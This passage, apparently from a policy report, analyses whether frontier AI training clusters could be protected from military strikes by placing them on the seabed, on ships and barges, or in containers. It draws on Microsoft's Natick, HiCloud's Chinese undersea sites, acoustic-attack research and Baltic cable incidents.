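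**Power.** The vessel took all its electricity from the Orkney grid, which supplies about 10,000 residents, and none directly from wind or tidal turbines. Cutler thought in 2020 that an offshore wind farm would probably power a vessel even in light winds, with a power line from shore as a last resort. That is plausible for one 240 kW vessel, but a gigawatt cluster would constantly need roughly the output of a major power station. It would very likely depend on large cables to shore, even with turbines nearby.

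### Why Microsoft stopped

Microsoft never built the larger pilot. In 2020 Cutler said the team had "done what we need to do" and that the company could use Natick if it was appropriate. InformationWeek's *Is the Future of Data Centers Under the Sea?* later reported that Microsoft had declined to comment on a third phase. In 2024 Noelle Walsh, the head of its cloud operations division, told Data Center Dynamics, "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world." The project had been quiet for years by then, though reports often give 2024 as the year it ended.

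Walsh said the project had worked and that Microsoft would apply what it had learned elsewhere. She also said the company had become "very focused" in its research and development. In a separate statement, Microsoft said it would keep using Natick as a research platform for ideas such as liquid immersion, in which servers sit in a tank of fluid. It did not say why it had decided against more vessels, and neither statement mentioned cost.

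Outside experts have offered their own explanations. Mark Seymour, an engineer at Cadence Design Systems, said in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* that the sea is very attractive for cooling but much less so for operations. He said people already complain about servicing servers in tanks on land, and that equipment underwater is also harder to upgrade. Fortune reported that other analyses suggest regulation may have played a part. Microsoft has not confirmed this, but it is believable, because Cutler told Microsoft Research in 2018 that the ocean looks like open space but is "very carefully regulated".

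Seymour's point about upgrades seems the strongest for frontier AI. Microsoft planned to leave each vessel down for about five years and then fit new servers. Training runs are growing so quickly that the chips in a vessel would fall far behind long before it came up. The old chips could still do inference, and the owner could sink new vessels for the next run, but would have to pay for a new hull, cable connection and installation each time, whereas an owner on land can put new racks in the same hall.

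Microsoft's decision is only moderate evidence against building a protected training cluster underwater, because the company was testing whether seabed servers made commercial sense for cloud customers. A government that feared a strike might pay much more and accept worse maintenance. Chinese companies have also continued to pursue the commercial case and have gone on to build larger undersea data centers, including a 24 MW project near Shanghai, according to Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers*.

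## China's undersea data centers and the exposure of equipment on the seabed

The 24 MW project near Shanghai belongs to HiCloud, a subsidiary of Highlander, a Chinese maker of marine navigation and communication equipment. HiCloud also has an older site off Lingshui, Hainan. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser found in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that no other company runs commercial data centers under the sea. They could not verify that Subsea Cloud, an American competitor, has any vessels in operation, and regulators said that NetworkOcean, a startup with plans for San Francisco Bay, lacked permits.

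### HiCloud's two sites

HiCloud put its first commercial module on the seabed off Lingshui in 2023, about 35 meters down. In February 2025 it added another, 18 meters long with 400 servers, but did not disclose the hardware, according to Data Center Dynamics. Cables connect the modules to a shore station that houses the power distribution, networking and monitoring equipment, as described in JW Insights' *Hainan Undersea Data Center runs smoothly*. About ten companies have signed up for work including AI training and inference, industrial simulation and game development, according to China Daily.

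HiCloud has not said how much power the Hainan modules use, but its plans allow an estimate. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Data hubs advance digital economy*, reported that it intends to deploy 100 modules in three phases. A manager at the local power company told China Services Info that the installed electrical capacity for all three phases is 24,000 kilovolt-amperes, which means 24 MW at most. That is an average of 240 kW per module, the same as Natick's Scottish vessel, or 0.6 kW for each of a module's 400 servers. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips needs more than 5 kW for the chips alone, so most of the modules cannot be full of such servers.

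The planned computing capacity is also modest. Teague and colleagues list a target of 2 exaflops (two billion billion operations a second) for the 100 modules, with no supporting benchmark. If HiCloud counts operations the way Nvidia does for AI work, about 2,000 H100s would match that, compared with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s used to train Grok 4.

The newer Shanghai site, off the Lingang Special Area, started operating in February 2026 and entered full commercial service in May. It is about 10 km from the coast and 10 meters under water, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Underwater data center linked to offshore wind farm off Shanghai coast*. The servers are in a 1,950-ton submerged cabin, but the power equipment is on a steel platform that rises 32 meters out of the sea, according to Caixin Global (2026). HiCloud chose this design after maintenance was a major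 problem in its 2020 pilot. The site can draw power from the adjacent wind farm, the onshore grid and diesel generators.

China Telecom and Shanghai Yidian are installing computing clusters in the cabin, according to Data Center Map's *HiCloud Lingang UDC*. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Karada yer kalmayınca dev sistemi okyanusa indirdiler* reports that the cabin has 192 racks on four levels and that the work there includes labeling data and developing Chinese language models.

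The first phase of the site has a capacity of 2.3 MW, as Zhang (2026) reported in *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*. That is 12 kW per rack, less than a tenth of what an NVL72 rack needs. Several news reports describe the site as a 24 MW data center, but 24 MW is the planned capacity. As of June, HiCloud was due to break ground on the second phase later in the year.

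| | Lingshui, Hainan | Lingang, Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | About 35 m | About 10 m, with a platform above the surface |
| Distance to shore | Undisclosed; cables run to a nearby shore station | About 10 km |
| In place now | Two modules, about 800 servers | One cabin, 192 racks |
| Power now | Undisclosed; about 0.5 MW if both modules are average | 2.3 MW |
| Planned power | Up to 24 MW | 24 MW |
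| Chips | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; China Telecom has installed GPUs |
| Share of the 1 GW benchmark when complete | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Together, the finished sites would supply less than half the power of the largest training runs on Poleg's chart. Seetao, a trade news site, reported that HiCloud plans a total of up to 500 MW of wind-powered undersea data centers. At Shanghai's price of 1.6 billion yuan ($228 million) for 24 MW, that would cost nearly $5 billion. HiCloud had raised a little over 100 million yuan (about $14 million) by 2025, according to the Lin-gang Special Area's *UDC leader in Lin-gang launches new era of computing power upgrading* (2025). Building anything close to 500 MW would depend on state support, which the company expects if the Shanghai project succeeds, according to Scientific American.

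Efficient cooling is a weaker reason to build these sites than it seems. HiCloud claims that its Shanghai site uses 1.15 times as much power in total as its computers do, a slightly worse ratio than Microsoft's modern data centers on land had in 2018.

### Training a frontier model on the seabed

Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents for training a model would draw 150 to 200 MW and fill 75 to 100 vessels of 2 MW each. They are not very concerned about power and cooling, since undersea power cables already carry gigawatts.

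The network's copper cables work up to about three meters between racks, and the cheaper kinds of optical link up to about 50 meters, so the racks and switches have to be close together. The links also need constant maintenance. Technicians often fix a bad one by unplugging the transceiver (the part that turns electrical signals into light), cleaning it and plugging it back in, which nobody can do inside a sealed vessel.

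The best public evidence on how often large runs break down comes from Meta, which trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, the 1 GW benchmark cluster would stop about 220 times a day. A five-year chip life implies a similar number, 250 chip failures a day, though many interruptions need only a restart.

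Natick's low failure rate is not very reassuring here because, as Teague and colleagues point out, dry nitrogen does not prevent faults in optical links. They conclude that a rich state could work around these faults with spare links and chips, but the project would cost much more and finish much later than on land. Building underwater would make sense only if the state's main aim was to hide the cluster.

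Shanghai's platform makes the power equipment easier to service, but the chips and most of the network are still below the surface. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, has noted that a repair at sealed sites such as Hainan may mean lifting the whole module. Subsea Cloud claims it can retrieve one of its vessels in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

### How hard it would be to find

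Shanghai's local government has published the location of HiCloud's undersea data center. *World's first underwater data center drives sustainable computing* (Lin-gang Special Area, 2026) places it between the two phases of Lingang's offshore wind farm, next to the turbines, so an attacker would not have to search for it.

A government that kept its site secret would be in a better position, because water hides most of what gives away a data center on land. Heat is the best example. Teague and colleagues treat the sea as a stream that flows past the cluster and carries the heat away, so the warming equals the heat output divided by the flow and by the heat capacity of seawater. For a 200 MW cluster 100 meters wide, with the heat mixed through the top 10 meters of water, the current needed to keep the warming below 0.3°C is:

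200 million W ÷ (4 million J per cubic meter per °C × 0.3°C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 m/s

Coastal currents are usually well above that, and the sea surface varies naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C, so a satellite would probably detect nothing. A gigawatt cluster of the same width would need a current five times as fast, about 0.8 m/s, which is much less common. The slower current would be enough if the vessels formed a line 500 meters wide across it, but the links between them would then be longer. Sheltered bays and lakes would not work, since even 150 MW would warm almost still water by 0.7 to 2.4°C.

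The missing heat signature would also make damage harder to confirm, because a thermal camera could not show whether the cluster was still running.

An undersea cluster's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a sonobuoy, a floating listening device that an aircraft can drop, could detect this hum from 5 to 20 km away. Their estimate of its loudness is uncertain by 15 decibels either way, so the range could be quite different. A listener would probably have to enter the owner's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast, and distinguish the data center from ships' generators, pumping stations and wind farms, which hum at the same frequencies. A robot submarine could identify the data center by imaging the seabed with sonar, though an alert coast guard might hear it.

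Construction is much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that a frontier cluster needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and satellite radar can spot those that stop broadcasting. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, so intelligence agencies already watch the shipyards that would make the data center's steel vessels. Every repair would also bring ships back to the same place.

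An attacker who sees the cable ship just once will know where the cluster is for years. Identifying the cluster's purpose is as difficult as it is on land, because the attacker can't tell from a cable ship which model the chips are training. Teague and colleagues think that a state with something to hide would do better to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where workers and equipment could come and go without attracting attention.

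### Sound attacks on submerged disks

Water carries sound much better than air does, which makes underwater data centers vulnerable in a way that those on land mostly aren't. A hard disk reads and writes data with a tiny head that hovers over a spinning platter, and strong vibration can push the head off its track. In *AquaSonic*, Sheldon, Zhu and colleagues (2024), from the University of Florida and Japan's University of Electro-Communications, tested how badly this could affect an underwater data center. They put a server with four hard disks in a metal box, submerged it in a laboratory tank and later in a lake, and played sound at it through a commercial underwater speaker.

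The disks were grouped so that the storage would keep working if any one of them failed. The sound slowed the group by 17% to 100%, depending on the volume. At high volume two disks dropped out, the storage failed, and the programs that relied on it stayed frozen after the sound stopped. In another test, software that spreads files across many servers dropped the submerged one after 2.4 minutes. The experiments permanently ruined three disks. In the lake, the speaker cut writing speed by 61% from 6.35 meters away, the greatest distance the dock allowed.

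These effects are serious, but the test used only one server in a thin aluminum box, while real vessels are thick steel cylinders. The researchers therefore simulated a Natick-style vessel and a military-grade sonar. They estimated that with the source a kilometer away, the hull would still move by 131 nanometers, compared with the roughly 7 nanometers that disk heads tolerate.

The kilometer figure is probably far too high. In the simulation, the hull moves only about a tenth less at a kilometer than at close range, which is roughly the loss expected from water absorbing the sound. But sound also weakens as it spreads out. Under the rule that Teague and colleagues use for shallow water, the movement would fall from 146 nanometers at six meters to about 3 at a kilometer. The simulation also covers only the hull, and the disks inside could move more or less. The demonstrated threat is therefore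 a speaker a few meters away, which a small underwater robot could carry.

The researchers also tried defenses. Sound-absorbing panels trapped heat, and a louder source could overcome them. Active noise cancellation would have to fill the surrounding water with loud sound, which could harm whales and fish. They prefer software that detects when several neighboring disks slow down at once. In their tests, it caught 98.2% of attacks with no false alarms. An operator could then move the work to copies of the data elsewhere.

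An operator would have to respond quickly to an acoustic attack. Abdullah, Blow and colleagues (2025) warn in *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* that storage can fail after about 85 seconds of sound, while automatic safeguards may take up to 15 minutes to respond. Their system, which uses one underwater microphone on the vessel and another on a patrol robot, located the source to within a meter and succeeded more than 90% of the time in most scenarios.

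The effect of sound on hard disks matters little for a cluster designed for AI training, because it can use solid-state drives. These have no moving parts, and the sound hardly affected them in the Florida tests. Cloud companies keep 80 to 90% of their data on hard disks because they are cheaper, but a training cluster needs little storage relative to its cost. A saved copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes. At the $60 to $80 per terabyte that Sheldon and colleagues give for solid-state drives, storing a thousand copies would cost at most $160,000. The extra data needed to restart a run might multiply that several times, but the total would still be tiny compared with the $26 billion cost of a gigawatt's servers and networks. Switching to solid-state drives would cost more for an underwater general-purpose cloud site. Nobody has published similar tests on pumps or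 optical links, so a cluster without hard disks is not necessarily immune.

### Cables and pipes at known positions

Explosives and ships' anchors are more worrying than speakers. On September 26, 2022, explosions near the Danish island of Bornholm tore open three of the four Nord Stream gas pipes between Russia and Germany. The pipes lay about 80 meters down, more than twice as deep as HiCloud's Hainan modules, and their route was public.

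Denmark, Germany and Sweden told the UN Security Council in 2023 that the Nord Stream explosions were deliberate. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without charging anyone. German prosecutors suspect a small group of Ukrainians who sailed to the site on a rented yacht, and Italian police arrested one of the suspects in August 2025, nearly three years after the attack. Ukraine's government denies any involvement. If the prosecutors are right, a few divers with a sailing boat could damage a seabed cluster's cable as drones damaged data centers in the Gulf, and the owner might not know for years who did it.

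Data cables in the Baltic Sea have broken without explosives. In November 2024, one between Sweden and Lithuania and another between Finland and Germany failed within about a day of each other. Repair ships fixed both in under two weeks. Suspicion fell on a Chinese cargo ship that had dragged its anchor, but Swedish investigators could not establish whether the crew had done it on purpose.

Estlink 2, a 650 MW power cable between Finland and Estonia, broke on December 25, 2024. Finnish authorities boarded the tanker *Eagle S* the next day and later charged three of its officers with dragging its anchor across the cable. The officers denied doing so deliberately. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on what had happened.

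Estlink 2 was out of service for about six months, longer than a frontier training run. It carried roughly two-thirds of the power that the 1 GW benchmark cluster needs for its computing equipment alone, so a cluster relying on a single cable of that type could lose half a year of operation if an anchor cut the cable. A broken data cable would matter much less, because repairs are faster and a training run can continue for a while without it.

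An owner could lay several power cables along different routes. The Shanghai data center has two main 35-kilovolt cables for a planned 24 MW. At that ratio, a gigawatt would need more than 80 cables, which would be hard to lay or cut quickly. A few large cables would be far easier both to lay and to cut.

In all these cases, it was hard to prove who was responsible, which makes such attacks easy to deny. None of the cases involved a data center, and it is still disputed whether the Baltic breaks were sabotage. But a cluster's owner loses as much time to an anchor accident as to an attack.

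### Why a seabed data center is not like a missile submarine

Missile submarines are the main precedent for protecting something valuable under water. Nuclear powers count on them to survive a first strike because they move quietly and rarely communicate. A data center has little in common with them, but its heat is less of a problem than it might seem, because a moderate current would disperse it and nuclear submarines also release a lot of heat into the sea.

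It's also unclear whether a seabed data center is easier to detect by sound than a submarine. Navies work hard to make submarines quiet, and nobody has done the same for a data center's transformers. But the US Navy's long-range listening network relies on a layer of water roughly 600 to 1,200 meters down that carries sound for hundreds of kilometers. Data centers at 35 meters are in shallow coastal water, where sound fades faster and ship noise drowns it out.

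The main difference between a submarine and a seabed data center is that the submarine moves. A day after an enemy loses contact with a submarine traveling at 5 knots, it could be anywhere within about 220 km of its last known position, so the enemy has to find it again before every attack. An enemy has to find a data center only once, so the data center must stay undetected from the day its cable ship arrives.

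Submarines also carry their own power, from reactors that produce tens of megawatts for propulsion. A gigawatt cluster would need dozens of such reactors or a power cable from shore. The cable would lead to the cluster's position even if the cluster kept radio silence.

A navy can deter an attack if even one or two of its submarines survive, because each can launch its own missiles. But a few surviving vessels from a 500-vessel data center cluster could not finish a frontier training run in any useful time.

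### What the water stops

Depth protects against the weapons that damaged data centers in the Gulf and Russia. A flying drone with a small warhead would explode at the surface, tens of meters above HiCloud's Hainan modules. Fire, soot and firefighters' water seem to have done much of the harm at AWS's and Yandex's sites, but a sealed vessel full of nitrogen can't catch fire, and smoke from a fire elsewhere can't get in. The chips would probably survive a strike that knocked out their power.

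Water would not stop underwater weapons such as mines and torpedoes, and it transmits the shock of an explosion well. No one has published a test of how such a shock would affect a data center's hull or electronics. Teague and colleagues assume a spacing of 15 to 30 meters between the centers of neighboring vessels, at which one large explosion might damage several. An attacker would still have to destroy hundreds of vessels to eliminate a gigawatt cluster this way, and cutting off their power would be much easier.

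The power equipment is the weakest part of HiCloud's sites. At Hainan, a drone could hit the shore station, an ordinary building that handles power and networking for every module. At Shanghai, the power equipment is on the platform that makes the data center practical to maintain. The platform stands above the water in the open sea, within easy reach of a drone launched from a passing ship. HiCloud could bring in power from the wind farm or the grid, but power from either has to go through the platform.

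Owners could bury the shore station, build several of them or surround them with air defenses. They could protect the substation of a data center on land in the same ways, at lower cost and with technicians on site. The advantage of the seabed is that it protects the chips themselves, as a tunnel would. Scaled up, the price of the Shanghai project comes to about $9.5 billion per gigawatt, probably without the servers. That is far below the hundreds of billions that Hendrycks and colleagues expect a buried data center to cost, though a 24 MW project is a weak basis for estimating the price of one 40 times as large. A tunnel would cost more and take longer to build, but a technician could walk in and replace a failed link.

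## Data centers on ships and barges

A floating data center can cool its servers with the surrounding water, as HiCloud's undersea sites do, but technicians can walk aboard to repair them. Tugs can also tow it elsewhere. Several companies are developing floating data centers, mostly to avoid long waits for land and grid connections. According to Mediasat's *Samsung aims to build the world’s first large floating data center* (2026), no large one was operating anywhere in early December, and most designs would stay tied to the shore.

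### Google's barges and the barge in Stockton

Google applied for a patent on a floating data center in 2007 (Miller, *Samsung*, 2026). In 2013, structures made of shipping containers appeared on barges in San Francisco Bay and off Portland, Maine, and Scientific American's *San Francisco's bay barge mystery* gave the patent as one reason to think they were data centers. Google soon denied this and said it was exploring an interactive space where people could learn about new technology (MPR News, *Google*, 2013). Neither barge opened. Google sold the one in Maine, and a harbor official said the buyer would scrap the containers (*Google confirms it sold barge docked in Maine*, 2014). The other was towed 80 miles inland to Stockton, California (Consumerist, *What Happened To Those Google Barges?*, 2014).

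Stockton is also home to what is widely regarded as the first working floating data center. Nautilus Data Technologies, an American startup, opened it in 2021 on a 230-foot deck barge built in 1969. It has about 6.5 MW of computing capacity, and an AI company later took 2.5 MW of that. River water cools racks of around 55 kW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nautilus puts Stockton floating barge data center up for sale*. An NVL72 rack needs about twice that much.

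The shipyard towed the barge to Stockton for permanent mooring, according to Professional Mariner, and Showcase's sale listing, *1002 Embarcadero*, describes it as "permanently affixed". The barge depends on an 18-mile ring of fiber on land, according to Converge Digest's *Nautilus Floating Data Center connected via fiber*. Nautilus put it up for sale for $45 million in November 2024, although tenants had leased 86% of it. The company also shelved its plans for more barges unless a partner took them over. Two years later, Baxtel's *Nautilus Stockton* still listed the site as operational.

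### The new projects

Keppel, a Singapore infrastructure company, has made the most progress on a larger version. It started building a four-story, 25 MW floating data center in early 2026 and already has a big cloud company as a customer, according to w.media's *Singapore’s floating data center kicks off construction in Q1 2026* (2026).

Samsung's plans are bigger, but they have not reached construction. In October 2025 Samsung announced that it would work with OpenAI on data centers, "with a particular focus on the joint development of floating data centers". According to OpenAI's *Samsung and SK join Stargate*, the agreement was only to assess opportunities for more capacity. Samsung Heavy Industries, the group's shipbuilder, then chose a different partner for its first project, the Texas developer Mousterian. In July 2026 the two companies signed an engineering contract for units with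 50 MW of computing capacity each, and they plan to moor two of them at a riverbank in Texas.

By December the basic design was nearly finished, but Samsung will not get an order until Mousterian signs a tenant, probably an unnamed American cloud provider. Samsung is also discussing technical requirements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google, according to PortNews' *Samsung Heavy targets world-first 100 MW floating data centre in Texas*. Mousterian has promised 1.5 GW within 36 months, according to TechRadar's *Samsung showcases massive floating data center ship model*. That is very ambitious for a company without a tenant for its first 100 MW.

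Mitsui O.S.K. Lines (MOL), a Japanese shipping company, has the plan closest to a data center that sails. In July 2025 it agreed to develop a floating data center with Kinetics, an arm of Karpowership, which operates powerships (floating power plants). They planned to convert a 120-meter ship into a data center with 20 to 73 MW of capacity, according to SWZ|Maritime's *Kinetics and MOL to develop floating data centre platform* (2025). A powership could supply the electricity. MOL said that such ships could, "depending on conditions", keep computing while sailing, according to Marine Insight's *World’s First Floating Data Center Platform To Be Developed*.

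MOL has since scaled back its plans. In March 2026 it and the electronics company Hitachi started a feasibility study for a first ship in "2027 or later", according to The Maritime Executive's *MOL and Hitachi to Study Converting Old Ships to Floating Data Centers* (2026). The ships would stay in port and use land connections, as Maruccia reported in *Hitachi and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers*.

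Another Japanese shipping company, NYK, is testing a small data center on a floating platform in Yokohama. It runs on solar panels and batteries, and the test will end in March 2027 (Kshetri, *AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean*, 2026). For a commercial version, NYK and its partners chose to moor at existing quays. They consider access, telecommunications and independent power significant technical challenges farther offshore (MarineLink, *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports*, 2026).

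A few startups want to put data centers offshore. *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Panthalassa, based in Oregon, raised $140 million for a fleet of wave-powered floating data centers. Aikido Technologies has proposed putting a data center inside a floating wind turbine. Mocean Energy, a Scottish company, is designing units of 0.5 to 1 MW that run on waves, sunlight and batteries and communicate by satellite. Offshore magazine's *Seatrium and Mocean push offshore data center concepts* reported that Mocean intends them mainly for inference, which makes sense because a satellite link is far too slow to link them together for training.

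All the projects in this table use the surrounding water for cooling.

| Project | Computing power | Position | Electricity | Hulls for 1 GW | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nautilus, Stockton | 6.5 MW | Permanent river berth | Shore | 154 | Operating, offered for sale |
| Keppel, Singapore | 25 MW | Offshore supply base | Probably shore | 40 | Under construction, due 2028 |
| Samsung and Mousterian, Texas | Two units of 50 MW | Riverbank | Shore | 20 | Design nearly finished, no order |
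| MOL, converted ship | 20 to 73 MW | Port | Shore or powership | 14 to 50 | Feasibility study |
| Seatrium, Singapore | 30 MW | Jetty, on a barge without engines | On-board generators | 34 | Approved concept |
| Mocean, Scotland | 0.5 to 1 MW per unit | Offshore | Waves, sunlight, batteries | 1,000 to 2,000 | Concept |

Samsung also has a 200 MW design, which would reduce the count to five. In August 2026 ABS (2026), an American organization that checks ship designs against safety rules, gave it approval in principle, an early judgment that the concept is sound. This is well short of approval for a finished design.

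### How much power a ship can supply

A car carrier would have enough space for the benchmark cluster. MOL says that a typical one has 54,000 square meters of floor, more than ten times the footprint of the cluster's 6,500 racks. Electricity is much harder to provide. With water cooling, a gigawatt of computing would need about 1.1 GW in total, assuming an overhead close to Project Natick's.

A big container ship's main engine can deliver 60 MW or more, but it turns the propeller directly, and the ship's generators produce much less. Cruise ships and liners also generate the electricity for their propulsion motors, so they have more electricity to divert to a data center. The US Navy does not publish exact figures for its reactors, so the aircraft carrier figure below is a rough public estimate.

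| Ship | Electrical output | Number needed for 1.1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Large container ship | About 20 MW | 55 |
| *Akademik Lomonosov*, Russia's floating nuclear power plant | 70 MW | 16 |
| *Queen Mary 2*, ocean liner | About 117 MW, including power for propulsion | 10 |
| Ford-class aircraft carrier | About 250 MW, besides the power for its propellers | 5 |
| Largest powerships | 470 MW | 3 |

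An aircraft carrier costs around $13 billion, so five would cost more than the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt data center. Powerships are the realistic choice. Karpowership has more than 10,000 MW of powerships in 19 countries, so a gigawatt of floating generation is an ordinary commercial order. Larger nuclear barges are less certain. The Danish company Seaborg planned units of 200 to 800 MW, with commercial production from 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Partnership formed to deploy Seaborg's Power Barge*.

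Powerships that convert half of their fuel's energy into electricity would need about 3,800 tons of liquefied natural gas a day to generate 1.1 GW. A large gas carrier would have to arrive every three weeks, or the ships would need a pipeline from shore.

A single self-powered ship is much more practical. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) estimates that a data center on land with 100 MW of IT power holds about 130,000 H100 equivalents, so a ship with 50 MW would hold about 65,000. At the chips' theoretical top speed, the ship could repeat Grok 4's training in about 45 days. It would need about 65 MW to run the chips and sail slowly, and would burn about 280 tons of fuel oil a day. The largest container ships can carry more than 10,000 tons of fuel, enough for about five weeks.

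So a ship that trains a 2025 frontier model while crossing an ocean seems possible with existing marine engines, though nobody has built one. The same ship would need about three years to train a 2027 frontier model, which would take 25 times as much computation if the trend holds.

### Joining the hulls

A cluster of 20 Samsung units would have to work as one machine, which looks feasible at a quay. If each hull were 150 meters long, a row of 20 would stretch for 3 km, and light in a fiber would cross it in about 15 microseconds. Synchronous training of a trillion-parameter model needs 100 terabits a second, which 125 fiber links of 800 gigabits a second could carry. Technicians could plug in and replace the cables as they do between buildings, leaving some slack for tides and waves. In calm water, ships at anchor could also tie up side by side, as tankers do to transfer oil, and run cables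 across.

Once the ships leave the quay, they have to replace the fibers between them with radio or laser links. Even a laser link of 100 gigabits a second, if it could stay aimed from one rolling deck to another, would leave the chips idle most of the time. Matching the fiber connections at the quay would take a thousand such links, and fog would block them. A fleet at sea therefore operates as separate clusters, each limited to a single ship.

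Cooling also favors big harbors over small rivers. The Stockton barge returns its water about 2.5°C warmer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AI company to deploy 2.5MW at Nautilus Stockton floating data center*. A gigawatt cluster that warmed its water by the same amount would pump over 100 cubic meters a second, more than one and a half times the average flow of the Thames in London.

It is less clear how well AI servers would hold up on the water. Samsung and the server maker Supermicro plan to test them against humidity, salt and vibration, according to TechSpot's *Samsung is building floating data centers on ships* (2026). Experience at Stockton is weak evidence of how they would perform at sea, because Stockton is a river port far from ocean swells.

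### Finding and following a ship

International rules require cargo ships above 300 gross tons on international voyages to carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS). It broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed every few seconds under way and every few minutes at anchor. Shore stations and satellites pick up the signals, and websites publish them. A captain may switch the transponder off if broadcasting endangers the ship, and many did so in the Red Sea. Some tankers that evade sanctions broadcast false positions.

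Satellites can find a ship even when it isn't broadcasting its position. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and a steel hull shows up brightly against the sea. Analysts can compare the radar image with the record of AIS position broadcasts and pick out ships missing from the record. Other satellites locate ships by the signals from their navigation radars and radios. A ship on a training run could turn these off for long periods, because training can continue without a data link, but it would still appear in radar images.

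Knowing where a ship was is not enough to hit it. If a weapon arrives six hours after a satellite image was taken, a ship sailing at 15 knots could be anywhere within 167 km of its position in the image, an area of about 87,000 square kilometers, slightly larger than Austria. The attacker needs more frequent images, a drone that watches the ship, or a weapon that can search for it, none of which is necessary against a data center moored at a quay with a known address.

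A single data ship might hide best by looking like an ordinary one. A converted car carrier with its transponder on looks like hundreds of others. Its heat would not necessarily give it away, because a large container ship at full speed burns fuel at about the same rate. The suspicious signs would be a year in a shipyard, a delivery of some 23,000 AI chips, and unusually high fuel use for a ship that sails slowly. An intelligence agency could learn of all three before the training run started or soon afterward. A gigawatt fleet with three powerships and regular gas deliveries could not hide.

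### What happened to ships in the Black Sea and the Red Sea

In recent wars, countries and armed groups without strong navies have hit ships. In April 2022 Ukraine said it had struck the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, with two missiles fired from the coast. Air defense was one of the cruiser's main roles, but it sank the next day. Russia blamed a fire that set off ammunition. American officials told reporters that US intelligence had helped Ukraine locate the ship.

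Ukraine has also built sea drones, small uncrewed boats that carry explosives. Ukraine says they sank three Russian warships in five weeks in early 2024. Ships in port were vulnerable too. In September 2023, Ukrainian cruise missiles hit a landing ship and a submarine in dry dock at Sevastopol.

The Houthis, the Iran-backed group that controls much of northern Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in November 2023. They landed a helicopter on the *Galaxy Leader*, a car carrier on charter to NYK, and held its crew for 14 months. MOL has considered converting the same type of ship. By the end of 2025 the Houthis had attacked more than 100 merchant ships with drones, missiles and sea drones, and sunk four.

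In these attacks, the Houthis could find and reach ships in a narrow sea, but they repeatedly misidentified them, sometimes because their information about a ship's owners was out of date. Identification was a weak step in the targeting chain there too, but the mistakes did not protect the ships that were hit.

Most of the ships stayed afloat, but a floating data center can fail long before it sinks. In June 2024 a sea drone struck the stern of the cargo ship *Tutor* and flooded its engine room. The ship took several days to sink, but a data center ship would have lost power and cooling within minutes of such a hit. A fire in the computing halls could also fill them with soot, as at Yandex. The ships attacked were mostly unarmed, though, and owners could protect a floating cluster much better.

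### Withdrawal and escorts

The best argument for ships is that they can leave a threatened area. Most container lines stopped using the Red Sea and sailed around Africa, beyond the reach of nearly all Houthi weapons. That detour adds a week or more to every trip for a cargo ship. A training ship would lose very little by moving, since it has no cargo to deliver.

Owners would do better to move a barge when a war looks likely, and accept some false alarms, than to wait for the first attack. AWS's Bahrain region was damaged on March 2, 2026, and attacked again on April 1. A tow at 5 knots covers about 220 km a day, so a barge in Bahrain could have left the Gulf between the two attacks, but only through the Strait of Hormuz, along Iran's coast. Yandex's three data centers went down within four days, which is hardly enough time to organize a tow.

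Attackers can also extend their reach. Russia moved much of its Black Sea Fleet from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, farther from Ukraine. In December 2025 Ukraine said one of its underwater drones had crippled a submarine there, but Russia denied this. The same month a Ukrainian security official said aerial drones had hit a tanker in the Mediterranean, more than 2,000 km from Ukraine.

MOL's original plan with Kinetics suggests that a moored cluster could move by having the data ship and its powership sail together to another port and restart there. The two vessels would have to disconnect first, so the training run would stop during the voyage and resume from its last saved copy. A two-week move would lengthen a two-month run by about a quarter, but replacing a bombed data center could take far longer.

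Naval escorts strengthen the case for putting data centers on ships. American destroyers shot down large numbers of Houthi drones and missiles, and the Houthis did not hit any US warship. The two merchant ships that the Houthis sank in July 2025 had no naval escort. At $38 billion, a gigawatt cluster would be worth nearly three aircraft carriers, and navies assign several escorts to a single carrier. But a destroyer has roughly 90 missile cells and normally has to return to port to reload them, and a ring of warships reveals which ship is valuable. Air defenses could also guard a data center on land, without the cost of a hull, but a building cannot move out of range.

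Current designs give up most of this advantage. Seatrium's barge has no engines. Samsung chose sheltered inland waterways in Texas to reduce the risk from hurricanes, but a barge there is no farther from hostile launch sites than a building on the nearby shore. To withdraw one of Samsung's 50 MW units, an owner would need tugs, a clear route down the river, and another berth with a fiber connection and about 55 MW of available power.

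## Data centers in containers and on trucks

A truck can take a data center anywhere there is a road, so there are many more places to hide one on a truck than on a barge. Companies have sold servers in shipping containers for about twenty years, and armies are now taking AI chips into the field. But a container is easy to move mainly because its power supply stays behind, and a gigawatt cluster needs an enormous one.

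### From Blackbox to Leviathan

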